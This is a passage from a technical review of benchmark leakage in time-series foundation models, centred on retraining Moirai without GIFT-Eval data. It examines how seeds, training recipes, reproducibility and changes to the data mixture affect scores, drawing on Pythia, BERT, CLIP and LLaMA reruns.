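The training settings are harder to reconstruct. Aksu and colleagues used the original training code and, for the models they trained, kept the original loss function and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). They list a batch size of 128, with 100 batches per epoch for 50 epochs, but these settings may apply only to the conventional neural networks in the benchmark. If they also applied to Moirai, each retrained model received only 5,000 updates, compared with 200,000 for Chronos. The paper gives no separate figures for Moirai and no learning rate for the retrained models.

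There is some doubt about which models produced which scores. The main text says the results come from retrained models, but the appendix on experimental settings says the team used public checkpoints for all foundation models. The appendix links to version 1.1 of Moirai, though its link for the small model leads to the base model. The most natural explanation is that the appendix passage describes the original models or remains from an earlier draft, but the paper does not say so.

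Evaluation settings could also have contributed to the gap. Moirai divides a series into patches (short blocks of consecutive values), and Aksu and colleagues fixed the patch size for each sampling interval. They also searched for the best amount of past data to give the model, from 1,000 to 8,000 values. They do not say whether they repeated this search for the original and retrained versions. The paper reports no seeds and only one set of scores for each model size, so it gives no estimate of how much the scores vary between runs.

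Comparing the two versions on the other 80 tests would have helped to separate these causes. According to the paper, neither version had trained on the datasets used in those tests, so a gap there would reflect the other changes and chance. Aksu and colleagues publish the retrained models' scores on all 97 tests but the originals' scores only on the 17 affected ones. The original checkpoints are public, so another evaluator could compute the missing scores without training anything.

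### What the comparison can support

The retrained models' scores are not reliable estimates of how the original checkpoints would have scored without the leaked data. If they were, the original large model without the leak would have forecast hourly M_DENSE data far worse than the base model and the seasonal naive method. That is possible, but a fault in the retrained model is a simpler explanation. Scores averaged over the whole benchmark should be steadier, but we can't tell by how much without the 80 missing comparisons.

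The comparison provides reasonable evidence that leakage helped the original model on some datasets. The five-minute Loop Seattle results are hard to explain otherwise, since the gaps for the base and large models are wide at the medium and long horizons and appear in both error measures. The size of the effect is much less certain. An average over all the leaked datasets hides the difference between Loop Seattle and datasets such as Restaurant, where there was hardly any gap.

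The rankings are better evidence about the retrained Moirai than about the released one. The retrained large model had an average rank of 5.99, second to PatchTST, a conventional network trained separately on each dataset, at 5.72. The large Chronos model averaged 8.31 and TimesFM 8.55. Both had trained on some of the test data, so any effect of leakage probably improved their scores. The retrained Moirai ranked ahead of them without this possible advantage, so its lead is fairly convincing. The rankings don't establish whether the released Moirai would have kept the same lead without its own leaked data.

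The results are also not a controlled comparison of architectures, because Aksu and colleagues retrained only Moirai and used the public versions of Chronos, TimesFM and VisionTS, each with its own training data. They found that the best foundation model varied from field to field and suggested that this was due to differences in the pretraining corpora and in the proportions of their sources. If so, a better score in one field may be weak evidence of a better architecture. To compare the architectures, an evaluator would have to train the rival models on the new corpus as well.

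### Whether every model should train on one corpus

Salesforce argues that inconsistent data splits make leakage more likely and models harder to compare, and it offers its corpus as a common basis for developing and evaluating models. Developers who use the corpus from the start don't need to reconstruct a clean version later.

Meyer and colleagues accept that retraining every model on a common corpus, with a common cutoff date, would prevent leakage and allow fair comparisons. They object mainly because retraining takes a lot of computing power and each additional architecture creates more opportunities for mistakes. The computation was manageable for Moirai, since Aksu and colleagues ran all their experiments on eight graphics processors, but it would be harder to manage for a benchmark covering dozens of models. The risk of mistakes is harder to dismiss, because even with most of Moirai's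 developers involved, the retrained large model produced results on M_DENSE that nobody has explained.

Their other objection is that requiring everyone to train on the same corpus removes the benefit of collecting more data. Developers have a reason to build larger corpora because models tend to improve with more data, parameters and computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws. The requirement mattered little for Moirai, which lost less than 1% of its data, but a developer with a much larger private corpus could lose a real advantage. The objection is strong if the aim is to choose a released model, because users benefit from its training data as well as its architecture, but it is much weaker if the aim is to compare architectures, which requires holding the data fixed.

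A clean corpus also does not solve every leakage problem. Models released before GIFT-Eval remain contaminated unless someone retrains them, and developers who add their own data have to check it for overlaps. Indirect leakage remains possible because the corpus has no common cutoff date. For example, it includes several other collections of five-minute traffic data, which may cover some of the same dates as the Loop Seattle tests. Meyer and colleagues therefore favour live benchmarks, which would let developers train on any data.

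## How much the same recipe varies from run to run

An evaluator needs to know how much models differ when the data and recipe stay the same to judge whether a bad run could explain the retrained large Moirai's poor forecasts of hourly M_DENSE data. The most extensive evidence comes from language models, where researchers have repeated pretraining dozens of times. Average scores usually stay steady across these runs, but scores on individual tests can differ by several points, and occasionally a run goes badly wrong.

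### Why identical recipes produce different models

A new seed can change the training examples as well as the initial weights and the data order. The code behind Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed changes which documents share a sequence.

Runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round almost every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips and programs combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of numerical differences between processors, notes that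 the units that multiply matrices also add numbers in their own internal ways. Spreading a run over 8 processors instead of 32 changes the order again, because the processors have to combine their gradients.

These differences start in the last digit, but training can amplify them. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the weights of two runs after $t$ steps. If both runs see the same batches, the update rule gives, for small differences,

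$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe its curvature. The difference grows along any direction in which the loss curves downwards. If it grew by 0.1% per step, a difference of one part in 100 million would become as large as the weights themselves in about 18,000 steps. Real growth is not this regular, and the approximation fails before the difference gets that large, but Pythia trains for 143,000 steps and Chronos for 200,000.

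Rounding can change a model's score even without retraining. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter language model varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of processors running it.

### Bitwise reproducible training

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, while a bitwise reproducible one also gives exactly the same result on different hardware. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, covers only one release on one platform. An evaluator with the original code and seed but a newer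 processor therefore has no guarantee of getting the same model.

Donaghy and colleagues met the stricter standard with Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. They fixed the order of every sum, which slowed computation somewhat, and stopped processors from merging a multiplication and an addition into a single operation that rounds once instead of twice. They also set extremely small numbers to zero on every machine, because Apple's graphics processors already do so. Different processors turn the same seed into different random numbers, so they computed each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of processors.

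The team released a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with the data and code, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. The method could also work for much larger models, since DeepSeek has made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

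Even this would not automatically give an evaluator a clean twin of a released model. Open-1B's code joins documents end to end and cuts them into windows of 4,097 tokens (words or parts of words), so deleting one document shifts the text in later windows. Setting the loss on the leaked text to zero, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, would avoid this shift and show exactly what that run would have produced without the leak. But training can amplify a deliberate change as it does a rounding error, so the difference in scores would still mix the leak's usual benefit with luck.

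### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models for *PolyPythias* to measure the effect of the seed. They used nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and kept the original data, code and hyperparameters. Including the original models, there were ten runs per size.

On four of the eight language tasks tested, including the logic test LogiQA and the harder of two sets of school science questions, every model did about as well as guessing, so these tasks are of little use for measuring the effect of the seed. Accuracy was generally consistent between seeds on the other four: the easier science set (ARC-Easy), a second science test (SciQ), the physical reasoning test PIQA, and a test of predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA).

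The researchers then looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of the four tasks. They found only two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, which were also the only runs whose training loss suddenly spiked. Seed 4 did much worse than seed 3. In the published regression, its average standardised accuracy is about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean for that size, compared with about 0.6 for seed 3. The other eight runs at that size were all slightly above the mean. The test for outliers is lenient because, with only ten runs, a very bad run inflates the standard deviation used to judge it.

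Only two of the fifty runs went bad, but both were among the ten largest models. An evaluator who trained one such model without a benchmark's data and happened to use seed 4 could easily have blamed the missing data for its poor score. A plot of the training loss would have shown signs of trouble. Stopping a bad run early would be harder, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably from statistics of the weights.

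Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers to many questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On ARC-Easy and SciQ, agreement with the original seed ended at about 0.5. If models choose among four options equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25 and $p_o$ is about 0.63, so the two models disagree on more than a third of the questions. Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000. The researchers suspect that the models were then all giving the same wrong default answers.

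### Retraining Pythia-160M with its original seed

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model twice, using its original seed for both the initial weights and the data order. One rerun used the original version of the training code and the other used a newer version. Both ran on 8 processors, while the original run used 32.

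They measured subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through apparently unrelated data. For example, they trained a "teacher" model to favour dogs and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the lists and measured how much more likely it became to name the dog as its favourite animal. They trained control students on lists from a model without the preference.

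This kind of transfer is usually strongest between copies of the same model. In the team's wider set of Pythia experiments, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model came to favour the animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had the same initial weights but different data orders, 47% of students did, with a median gain of 6 points. When both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

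The rerun on the original code became better at passing preferences to copies of itself at about the same stage of training as the released model did. But even though the rerun repeated the original data order, preferences transferred between it and the released model only about as strongly as between models with the same initial weights and different data orders.

The rerun on the newer code differed more, and its transfer improved much less during training. The old code reached the minimum learning rate around step 115,000 and stayed there, while the newer code kept lowering the rate until the end, which made its learning rate summed over the run about 6% higher. The listed settings were the same, so an evaluator could easily have mistaken this change of recipe for random variation.

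Tang and colleagues also found a mistake in three extra models released with PolyPythias. These models were supposed to have new initial weights and Pythia-160M's original data order, but by the first training step the original model's weights had replaced the new ones. The optimiser apparently still held information from one gradient calculated with the discarded weights, and that was enough to change the next update. By the end of training, the three models' weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order. The mistake does not seem to affect the 45 main runs, since the three that the team checked did start from different weights.

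These results are strong evidence that retraining does not reproduce the same weights, but weak evidence about benchmark scores, because preference transfer probably depends on details of the weights that have little effect on accuracy.

### Twenty-five reruns of BERT

An earlier project comes closer to what a benchmark evaluator does. Sellam and colleagues at Google trained 25 new versions of the language model BERT and compared them with the original checkpoint. They had the original code but not the exact data, so they used a newer collection of books and Wikipedia articles assembled in the same way. They also trained on full-length sequences throughout, whereas the original used shorter ones for the first 90% of training. They could not reproduce the original exactly with either one million or two million steps, and chose two million for the release.

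Each model was fine-tuned five times for each task in GLUE, a collection of language tests, and the results were averaged. On most tasks, the released model's score fell within the range of the 25 reruns of its training recipe. It beat all the reruns at recognising duplicate questions, and did worse than them on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage.

If the original were just another run of the same recipe, it would have a 2 in 26 chance, or about 8%, of coming first or last on any one test. Across eight GLUE tasks and two versions of SQuAD, one such result would be unsurprising. But the original also had such a result on SQuAD, which suggests that the changes in data or settings mattered too. The researchers also suggest a mixture of chance and differences in training. They could not have made this comparison with only one rerun.

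The team also developed the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for including the variation between seeds in a confidence interval. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the trained models and a random sample of the test questions, both with replacement, and recalculates the average score. The spread of these averages reflects both the limited number of runs and the limited number of questions.

### Stable averages and unstable tests

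*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, trained three times, each with a different random seed. The table shows the average over ten general language tests, the scores on two of those tests, and the scores on BLiMP, a grammar test that measures whether models prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one. All scores are percentages.

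| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tests, average | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 69.8 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 0.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| BLiMP, overall | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 1.6 |
| BLiMP, pronoun reference | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 0.1 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 6.9 |
| BLiMP, words such as "ever" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 |

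Each score is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training, so scores from the final checkpoints alone could well differ more. Scores can also change sharply within one run. In a longer experiment, a model first trained on artificial bracket sequences fell from 79.5 to 64.4 on BLiMP between 84 billion and 100 billion tokens, while its average on the general tests rose from 56.8 to 59.1.

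Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, report an even smaller spread. The average score of three runs deviated by only 0.1 points, although individual tasks varied more. But the runs shared the first 90% of training and differed only in the data for the last 10%, when the learning rate was already low. The figure is therefore too small to use as an estimate of how much fully independent runs would differ.

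Benchmarks that require fine-tuning add another source of variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2) across five fine-tuning seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. These figures matter less for zero-shot forecasting benchmarks, which use the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

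Averages are steadier partly because differences on individual questions cancel out. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 200 of them exactly one model is right. If each model is equally likely to be the one that is right on each of those 200 questions, independently of the others, the difference between their total scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14 questions. That is 1.4 percentage points, even though the models differ in correctness on 20% of the test. On a test of 100 questions with the same rate of disagreement, the standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points.

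Differences between runs cancel out less when questions depend on the same skill. The questions in one part of BLiMP all test related grammar rules, so a model that handles one rule badly may get many of them wrong. Adding more questions of the same kind would not make the score much more stable.

The same applies to averages over several tests. If each of $m$ tests has variance $\sigma^2$ between seeds and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

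$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Van der Wal and colleagues scaled each of their four informative tests to a variance of 1 and found that the average of the four had a variance of between 0.58 and 0.98, depending on model size. It would have been 0.25 if the tests were unrelated, so runs that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The 0.98 is for the largest models, where most of the variance came from the one run that went badly wrong.

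### Separating a leak from a lucky run

A steady overall average has limited use for detecting a leak, because averaging also dilutes the leak's effect. If the leak lowered the original Moirai's error by 0.10 on each of the 17 leaked GIFT-Eval tests, it would lower a simple average over all 97 by only about 0.018. If chance variation is independent and equally large on every test, the leak's effect relative to the noise is only $\sqrt{17/97}$, or about 42%, as large in the full average as in the average of the 17 leaked tests.

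The evaluator can make better use of the clean tests by subtracting the two models' gap on them from their gap on the leaked tests. This removes luck that affects all tests equally, so a generally bad run, like seed 4, would be less likely to be mistaken for a leak effect. Subtraction would not correct for a failure on only one dataset, which may be what happened to the large Moirai on hourly M_DENSE data. For that, the evaluator has to train the model again with other seeds.

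The figures for language models may not apply to forecasting models, which have different data and measures of error. In the stock index experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the estimated effect of the same leak varied widely between seeds, though their model was far smaller than Moirai.

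## How training settings and missing recipe details change the result

More reruns cannot correct a wrong setting, such as the altered learning-rate schedule in the rerun of Pythia on newer code. An evaluator who has to guess a published model's settings will probably introduce more such differences.

### What an outside team has to guess

The learning rate usually climbs to a peak during a warm-up period and then falls to a final value, but a developer may publish only the peak. The batch size and the number of steps together determine how many examples the model sees, and the sampling weights determine which sources they come from. Forecasting developers also augment their data, as Ansari and colleagues did by blending series. Developers must decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to release. Ansari and colleagues published most of these details for Chronos, but Aksu and colleagues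 did not give a learning rate for the retrained Moirai.

Many language model developers publish less than the full training recipe. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a low-budget language model, distinguishes between open-weight and open-recipe releases. An open-weight release leaves out the exact corpus, the order of the samples and the full training state, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the run. An open-recipe release adds the code, detailed configurations, and either the data or a way to rebuild it.

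Even a complete list of settings may not explain how the developer chose the released checkpoint. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines about 200 randomly chosen model cards for fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Developers post these cards to describe their models. Of the cards, 65% listed the training hyperparameters and 56% listed a fixed seed. Only three reported results from more than one run, and none reported how often runs fail.

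If developers publish the best of several training runs, a faithful rerun would look worse on average just because nobody selected it. With normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical run. This problem is more likely with small forecasting models than with large language models, because developers can afford to train small models several times.

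### Why keeping the old settings is not neutral

The best training settings depend on the data, so settings that a developer tuned for the original corpus may suit the corpus without benchmark data less well. An evaluator who knows every setting might still reasonably keep them all and change only the data.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, studied this problem in proxy runs, the small training runs that developers use to choose data for a large model. They explain it with a single update. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the training data, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on separate validation data, $H$ the curvature of $\ell_{\text{val}}$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. One update changes the validation loss by about

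$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2}b, \qquad a=\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell, \quad b=\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell.$$

Here $a$ measures how closely the direction that improves the training loss matches the one that improves the validation loss. When $b$ is positive, it penalizes overshooting, and the penalty grows with the square of the learning rate.

In an invented example, one corpus has $a=1.0$ and $b=20$, and another has $a=0.9$ and $b=10$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first corpus lowers the loss more, by 0.0090 against 0.0085. At 0.04, the second lowers it more, by 0.028 against 0.024. Both results are correct, but an evaluator who tried only one learning rate would not see that the ranking changes.

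Wang and colleagues tested 23 corpora: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile (a text collection), three well-known web corpora, six blends of higher- and lower-quality web text, and four versions of the web corpus DCLM with stricter filters for repeated text. They trained models from three families, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, in more than 20,000 runs. For the larger models, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) separately for each corpus. They then checked whether training small models with fixed settings gave the same ranking of the corpora.

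Small models trained at standard learning rates often ranked the training corpora differently from tuned large models. With a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the DCLM corpus gave better results than a more strictly filtered version of it at one learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one. This reversal appeared in both the validation loss and the average accuracy on five benchmarks, with three seeds per setting. Across all the corpora, the rank correlation between the small models and the tuned large models was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

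With the billion-parameter Pythia model, a blend with 70% higher-quality text looked like the best of six at a learning rate of 0.003. But once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each blend, the 70% blend's loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% blend's. Blends with more of the higher-quality text needed higher learning rates. Batch size, weight decay and amount of training affected the rankings much less, at least when the learning rate was small.

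The proposed remedy is to train the small models at a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. At rates below 0.0001, the rank correlation with tuned large models rose above 0.92. The squared term in the formula almost vanishes at such low rates, which explains why rankings are stable there but not why they should match the rankings of tuned models. In the invented example, the first corpus looks better at very low rates, but the second allows the larger improvement (about 0.04 against 0.025) when each has its best learning rate. The evidence for the remedy is therefore mainly experimental, although Wang and colleagues also prove a version of it for random-feature models, which are much simpler than the networks they trained.

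The remedy helps choose between corpora, but it can't produce a clean score, because a model trained at such a low learning rate learns too slowly to be useful. An evaluator still has to pick settings for the full run. Keeping the old settings may put the new corpus at a disadvantage, while tuning them again may give the retrained model an advantage that hides part of the leak's effect. It isn't obvious which comparison is right, since a developer without the leaked data would presumably have tuned the model on what remained. Wang and colleagues gave every corpus the same tuning budget, but an evaluator can do this only with access to the original corpus. The problem is probably minor when the leak is a tiny share of the data, as it was for Moirai, and more serious when the evaluator rebuilds the corpus from other sources.

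### Reproductions of CLIP and LLaMA

Two older projects followed a published recipe on a rebuilt corpus and reported scores for each task. OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with captions, and can then sort images into categories without further training. OpenAI released the weights but not the 400 million image-caption pairs it trained them on. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the same architectures on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size. They stayed close to the original recipe but used batches of up to about 90,000 pairs, compared with OpenAI's 32,768, and adjusted the learning rate to suit.

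The table compares models that each saw 13 billion examples. The last three columns give the accuracy of the reproduction, OpenCLIP, minus that of CLIP, in percentage points.

| Task | CLIP, large | OpenCLIP, large | Gap, large | Gap, medium | Gap, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 75.5 | 72.8 | −2.8 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Cars | 77.8 | 89.5 | +11.8 | +19.0 | +19.5 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 60.2 | +4.8 | +5.9 | +10.5 |
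| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.2 | 61.5 | +1.3 | −4.8 | +5.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50.6 | 49.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +9.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4 | 76.1 | −0.3 | +14.5 | −10.8 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 71.1 | 68.9 | −2.1 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.3 | 71.4 | +3.2 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.5 | 49.5 | −8.9 | −17.9 | −1.3 |

The two large models differ by only 0.7 points on average across the nine tasks, but the gaps on individual tasks range from −8.9 to +11.8. OpenCLIP is far better at recognising cars at every model size, which suggests a consistent difference between the corpora. The MNIST gap changes sign twice across model sizes, so it is weak evidence about the data.

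Cherti and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the data. In control experiments, changing the batch size moved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and two runs with identical settings differed by 0.4. Their explanation is plausible, particularly for cars, but they ran these controls only on ImageNet, where the gap was already small. Accuracy on house numbers and handwritten digits may be more sensitive to the training settings.

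Matching one headline score is also poor evidence of a successful reproduction. Another large OpenCLIP model, trained on 2 billion pairs and for longer, nearly equalled CLIP on ImageNet, at 75.2% against 75.5%. But when matching captions to images, it ranked the right image in its top five 71.1% of the time, against 61.1% for CLIP.

OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, released in 2023, reproduces Meta's language model LLaMA. Its developers trained on RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's corpus, using the published architecture and hyperparameters, and they describe the dataset as the only difference. At 7 billion parameters, LLaMA scored slightly higher on PIQA (78% against 76%), the harder ARC science questions (39% against 37%) and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference (68% against 67%). OpenLLaMA scored higher on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (60% against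 56%), and on the easier ARC questions (72% against 68%).

On those easier questions, adjusting the models' answer probabilities for the length of each answer widened OpenLLaMA's lead from 4 points to 16. Its published average over all tests is also higher, at 0.55 against 0.53, but the averages are equal without three rows of the table. One gives the length-adjusted ARC score, and the other two, for BoolQ and HellaSwag, seem to contain misplaced figures.

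The rebuilt corpus, RedPajama, may also have introduced benchmark data of its own. OpenLM Research suspected this because OpenLLaMA did unusually well on two tests, CB and WSC, and dropped both from its evaluation.

Hardware can also force a change in the recipe. Together AI, the company that released RedPajama, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on older processors that limited it to a 16-bit number format called FP16. The model lagged on tasks that compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The company suspected this was partly because FP16 prevented it from using the higher learning rate that OpenLLaMA had used.

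Retraining has since become cheaper. *Puro-2B* describes a model trained on RTX 5090 graphics cards for no more than $5,090, and calls it a "Poor Lab's Qwen2-1.5B", after a small open-weight model from Alibaba. At that price an evaluator could test several settings, but would still not know which ones the released model's developer used.

### Settings, size and data in a forecasting model

In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of many of these choices within one forecasting model, a standard transformer trained on GIFT-Eval's pretraining corpus plus artificial and blended series. The version whose blends included leaked test data had a CRPS of 0.480 on GIFT-Eval, the best of the models they compared, while the clean version scored 0.492.

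The model learns by predicting hidden patches of a series from the visible ones. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time, with these results:

| What they changed | Options | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | artificial only / real only / clean mix / leaky mix | 0.584 / 0.542 / 0.492 / 0.480 |
| Number of neighbouring patches hidden together | 1 / 4 / 8 | 0.514 / 0.482 / 0.480 |
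| Length of input | 2,048 / 4,096 / 8,192 values | 0.500 / 0.497 / 0.480 |
| Share of the series hidden | 20% / 40% / 60% / 80% | 0.484 / 0.480 / 0.484 / 0.482 |
| Number of quantiles predicted | 9 / 21 / 99 | 0.482 / 0.481 / 0.480 |

Larger models also did better. At a similar number of parameters, adding layers helped more than making each layer wider. Scores were still improving after 100,000 training steps, so the stopping point affects them too.

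Wen and colleagues conclude that data composition affects performance most, followed by the masking method and the input length. Data composition also produces the widest range of results in the table, even when the artificial-only version is excluded. Adding artificial and blended series to the real series lowered the CRPS from 0.542 to 0.492. Developers often keep their artificial data private, so an evaluator may be unable to rebuild that part of a corpus.

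A wrong guess about a single setting can also change the result more than the leak does. Hiding scattered single patches instead of blocks of eight worsens the result by 0.034, almost three times the 0.012 gap between the clean and leaky versions. If the two effects added up, an evaluator who removed the leak and also guessed the masking wrong would see a gap of 0.046 and might attribute all of it to the leak. The 0.012 gap doesn't isolate the effect of the leak either, because the leaky version had 10 million blended series and the clean one had 4 million.

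These results make the missing details of the Moirai experiment more important. If the retrained Moirai received only 5,000 updates, undertraining could explain part of its higher error, though different models may need different amounts of training. Wen and colleagues chose not to retrain rival architectures themselves, partly because differences in implementation would add too much variance.

### Predicting the effect of a setting

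If researchers could predict how a change of settings affects a model, an evaluator could correct for it. Let $\hat g(h)$ be the predicted error of a model trained with recipe $h$ on the clean corpus. The corrected score would be

$$L(D',h',s') - [\hat g(h') - \hat g(h)],$$

where $h'$ is the evaluator's recipe and $h$ the developer's. An evaluator who did not know $h$ could repeat the calculation for every plausible recipe and report the range.

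Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, built a predictor of this kind, called NCPL. They fine-tuned a small language model on the settings and final losses of 3,225 pretraining runs from two open projects. Their baseline was the Chinchilla law, which predicts loss from only the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $T$:

$$\ell(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}},$$

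where the other symbols are constants fitted to past runs. NCPL predicts how far a run will depart from this baseline, given its learning rate, schedule, batch size, optimiser and architecture. Its error was more than 40% lower than the Chinchilla law's on one project's runs and more than 20% lower on the other's. It also worked for runs with up to ten times the computing power of any in its training set.

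NCPL represents a run's training data only by a label for the project the run came from, which is its main weakness for correcting a retrained model. Zhang and colleagues expect it to fail on an entirely new dataset or architecture unless someone trains it further on relevant runs. They also removed unstable runs from its data, so NCPL does not predict which settings will make training unstable.

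In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues gave such predictors a harder test. They collected 682 language model training runs and had each predictor forecast the rest of the training curve from the first 20%. Some predictors used only the curve, while the language models used as predictors also received the settings, a description of the run and its code. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than repeating the last value. On pretraining runs, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.70, and a method that only extrapolates the curve scored 0.66, so reading the settings and code added little.

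The researchers also retrained NCPL on their own collection. Its skill was 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs in which one project varies a few settings) and 0.28 when it did not. An outside evaluator usually has no other runs from the released model's sweep, and often lacks the early part of that model's training curve too.

Predictions were much better for a single change that the researchers described exactly. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that stopped part of the network from learning after step 150. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which model would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098 nats (the unit of the loss), and the measured increase was 0.116. Correcting for the prediction would have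 removed about 84% of the difference. The remaining 0.018 is three times the standard deviation between seeds in one of the team's controlled sweeps.

Zhao and colleagues also reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39% by giving it the full curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726. A comparable archive of forecasting runs might make corrections practical for models such as Moirai, but the study covers only language models. The predictions are also for training metrics, so an evaluator would still have to convert a change in loss into a change in benchmark error.

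When a recipe omits a setting, evaluators can measure the resulting uncertainty by retraining with each plausible value and reporting the range of scores. Forecasting models are small enough to make this possible, although testing every combination of three values for each of three unknown settings takes 27 runs.

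## How changing the data mixture changes the model

Retraining without benchmark data changes the data mixture even if the evaluator reproduces every other training setting. How much this changes the model depends on how much data the evaluator removes and how much of the remaining data covers the same subject.

### What deleting a dataset does

Removing a leaked dataset from the training data changes the retrained model in three ways. The model can no longer recall the test values. It also loses general patterns it would have learned from the dataset, such as how traffic builds up before the morning rush hour, which would have helped it forecast traffic on roads that weren't in its training data. And if training stays the same length, the model trains on more of the other data. The first two changes raise the benchmark error, while the third can raise or lower it.

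The table shows an invented forecasting corpus before and after two deletions. One removes all the traffic data, and the other removes only a leaked traffic dataset that supplied 1% of the training examples.

| Source | Original share | All traffic deleted | Leaked dataset deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 40% | 57.1% | 40.4% |
| Traffic | 30% | 0% | 29.3% |
| Weather | 20% | 28.6% | 20.2% |
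| Sales | 10% | 14.3% | 10.1% |

Deleting a source with share $w$ multiplies every other share by $1/(1-w)$. If training uses 10 million examples and 30% are traffic data, deleting the traffic data raises the number of electricity examples from 4 million to 5.7 million. The evaluator could shorten training by 30% to keep it at 4 million, but the model would then receive fewer updates. Filling the gap with a new source would preserve both the number of electricity examples and the number of updates, but it would teach the model something the original never learned.

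These are shares of the examples used in training, not of the stored data. If a developer samples 100 datasets equally often, removing five raises each remaining dataset's share by 5.3%, even if those five hold only 0.02% of the data points.

When the evaluator deletes only the leaked data, all three changes count towards the leak effect. But evaluators may delete more than they need to, for example by removing every traffic dataset because they can't tell which ones overlap with the test. The effect of the extra deletion should then be counted with the effects of the other data changes, and it can make the leak look more helpful than it was.

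### Pythia with and without duplicates

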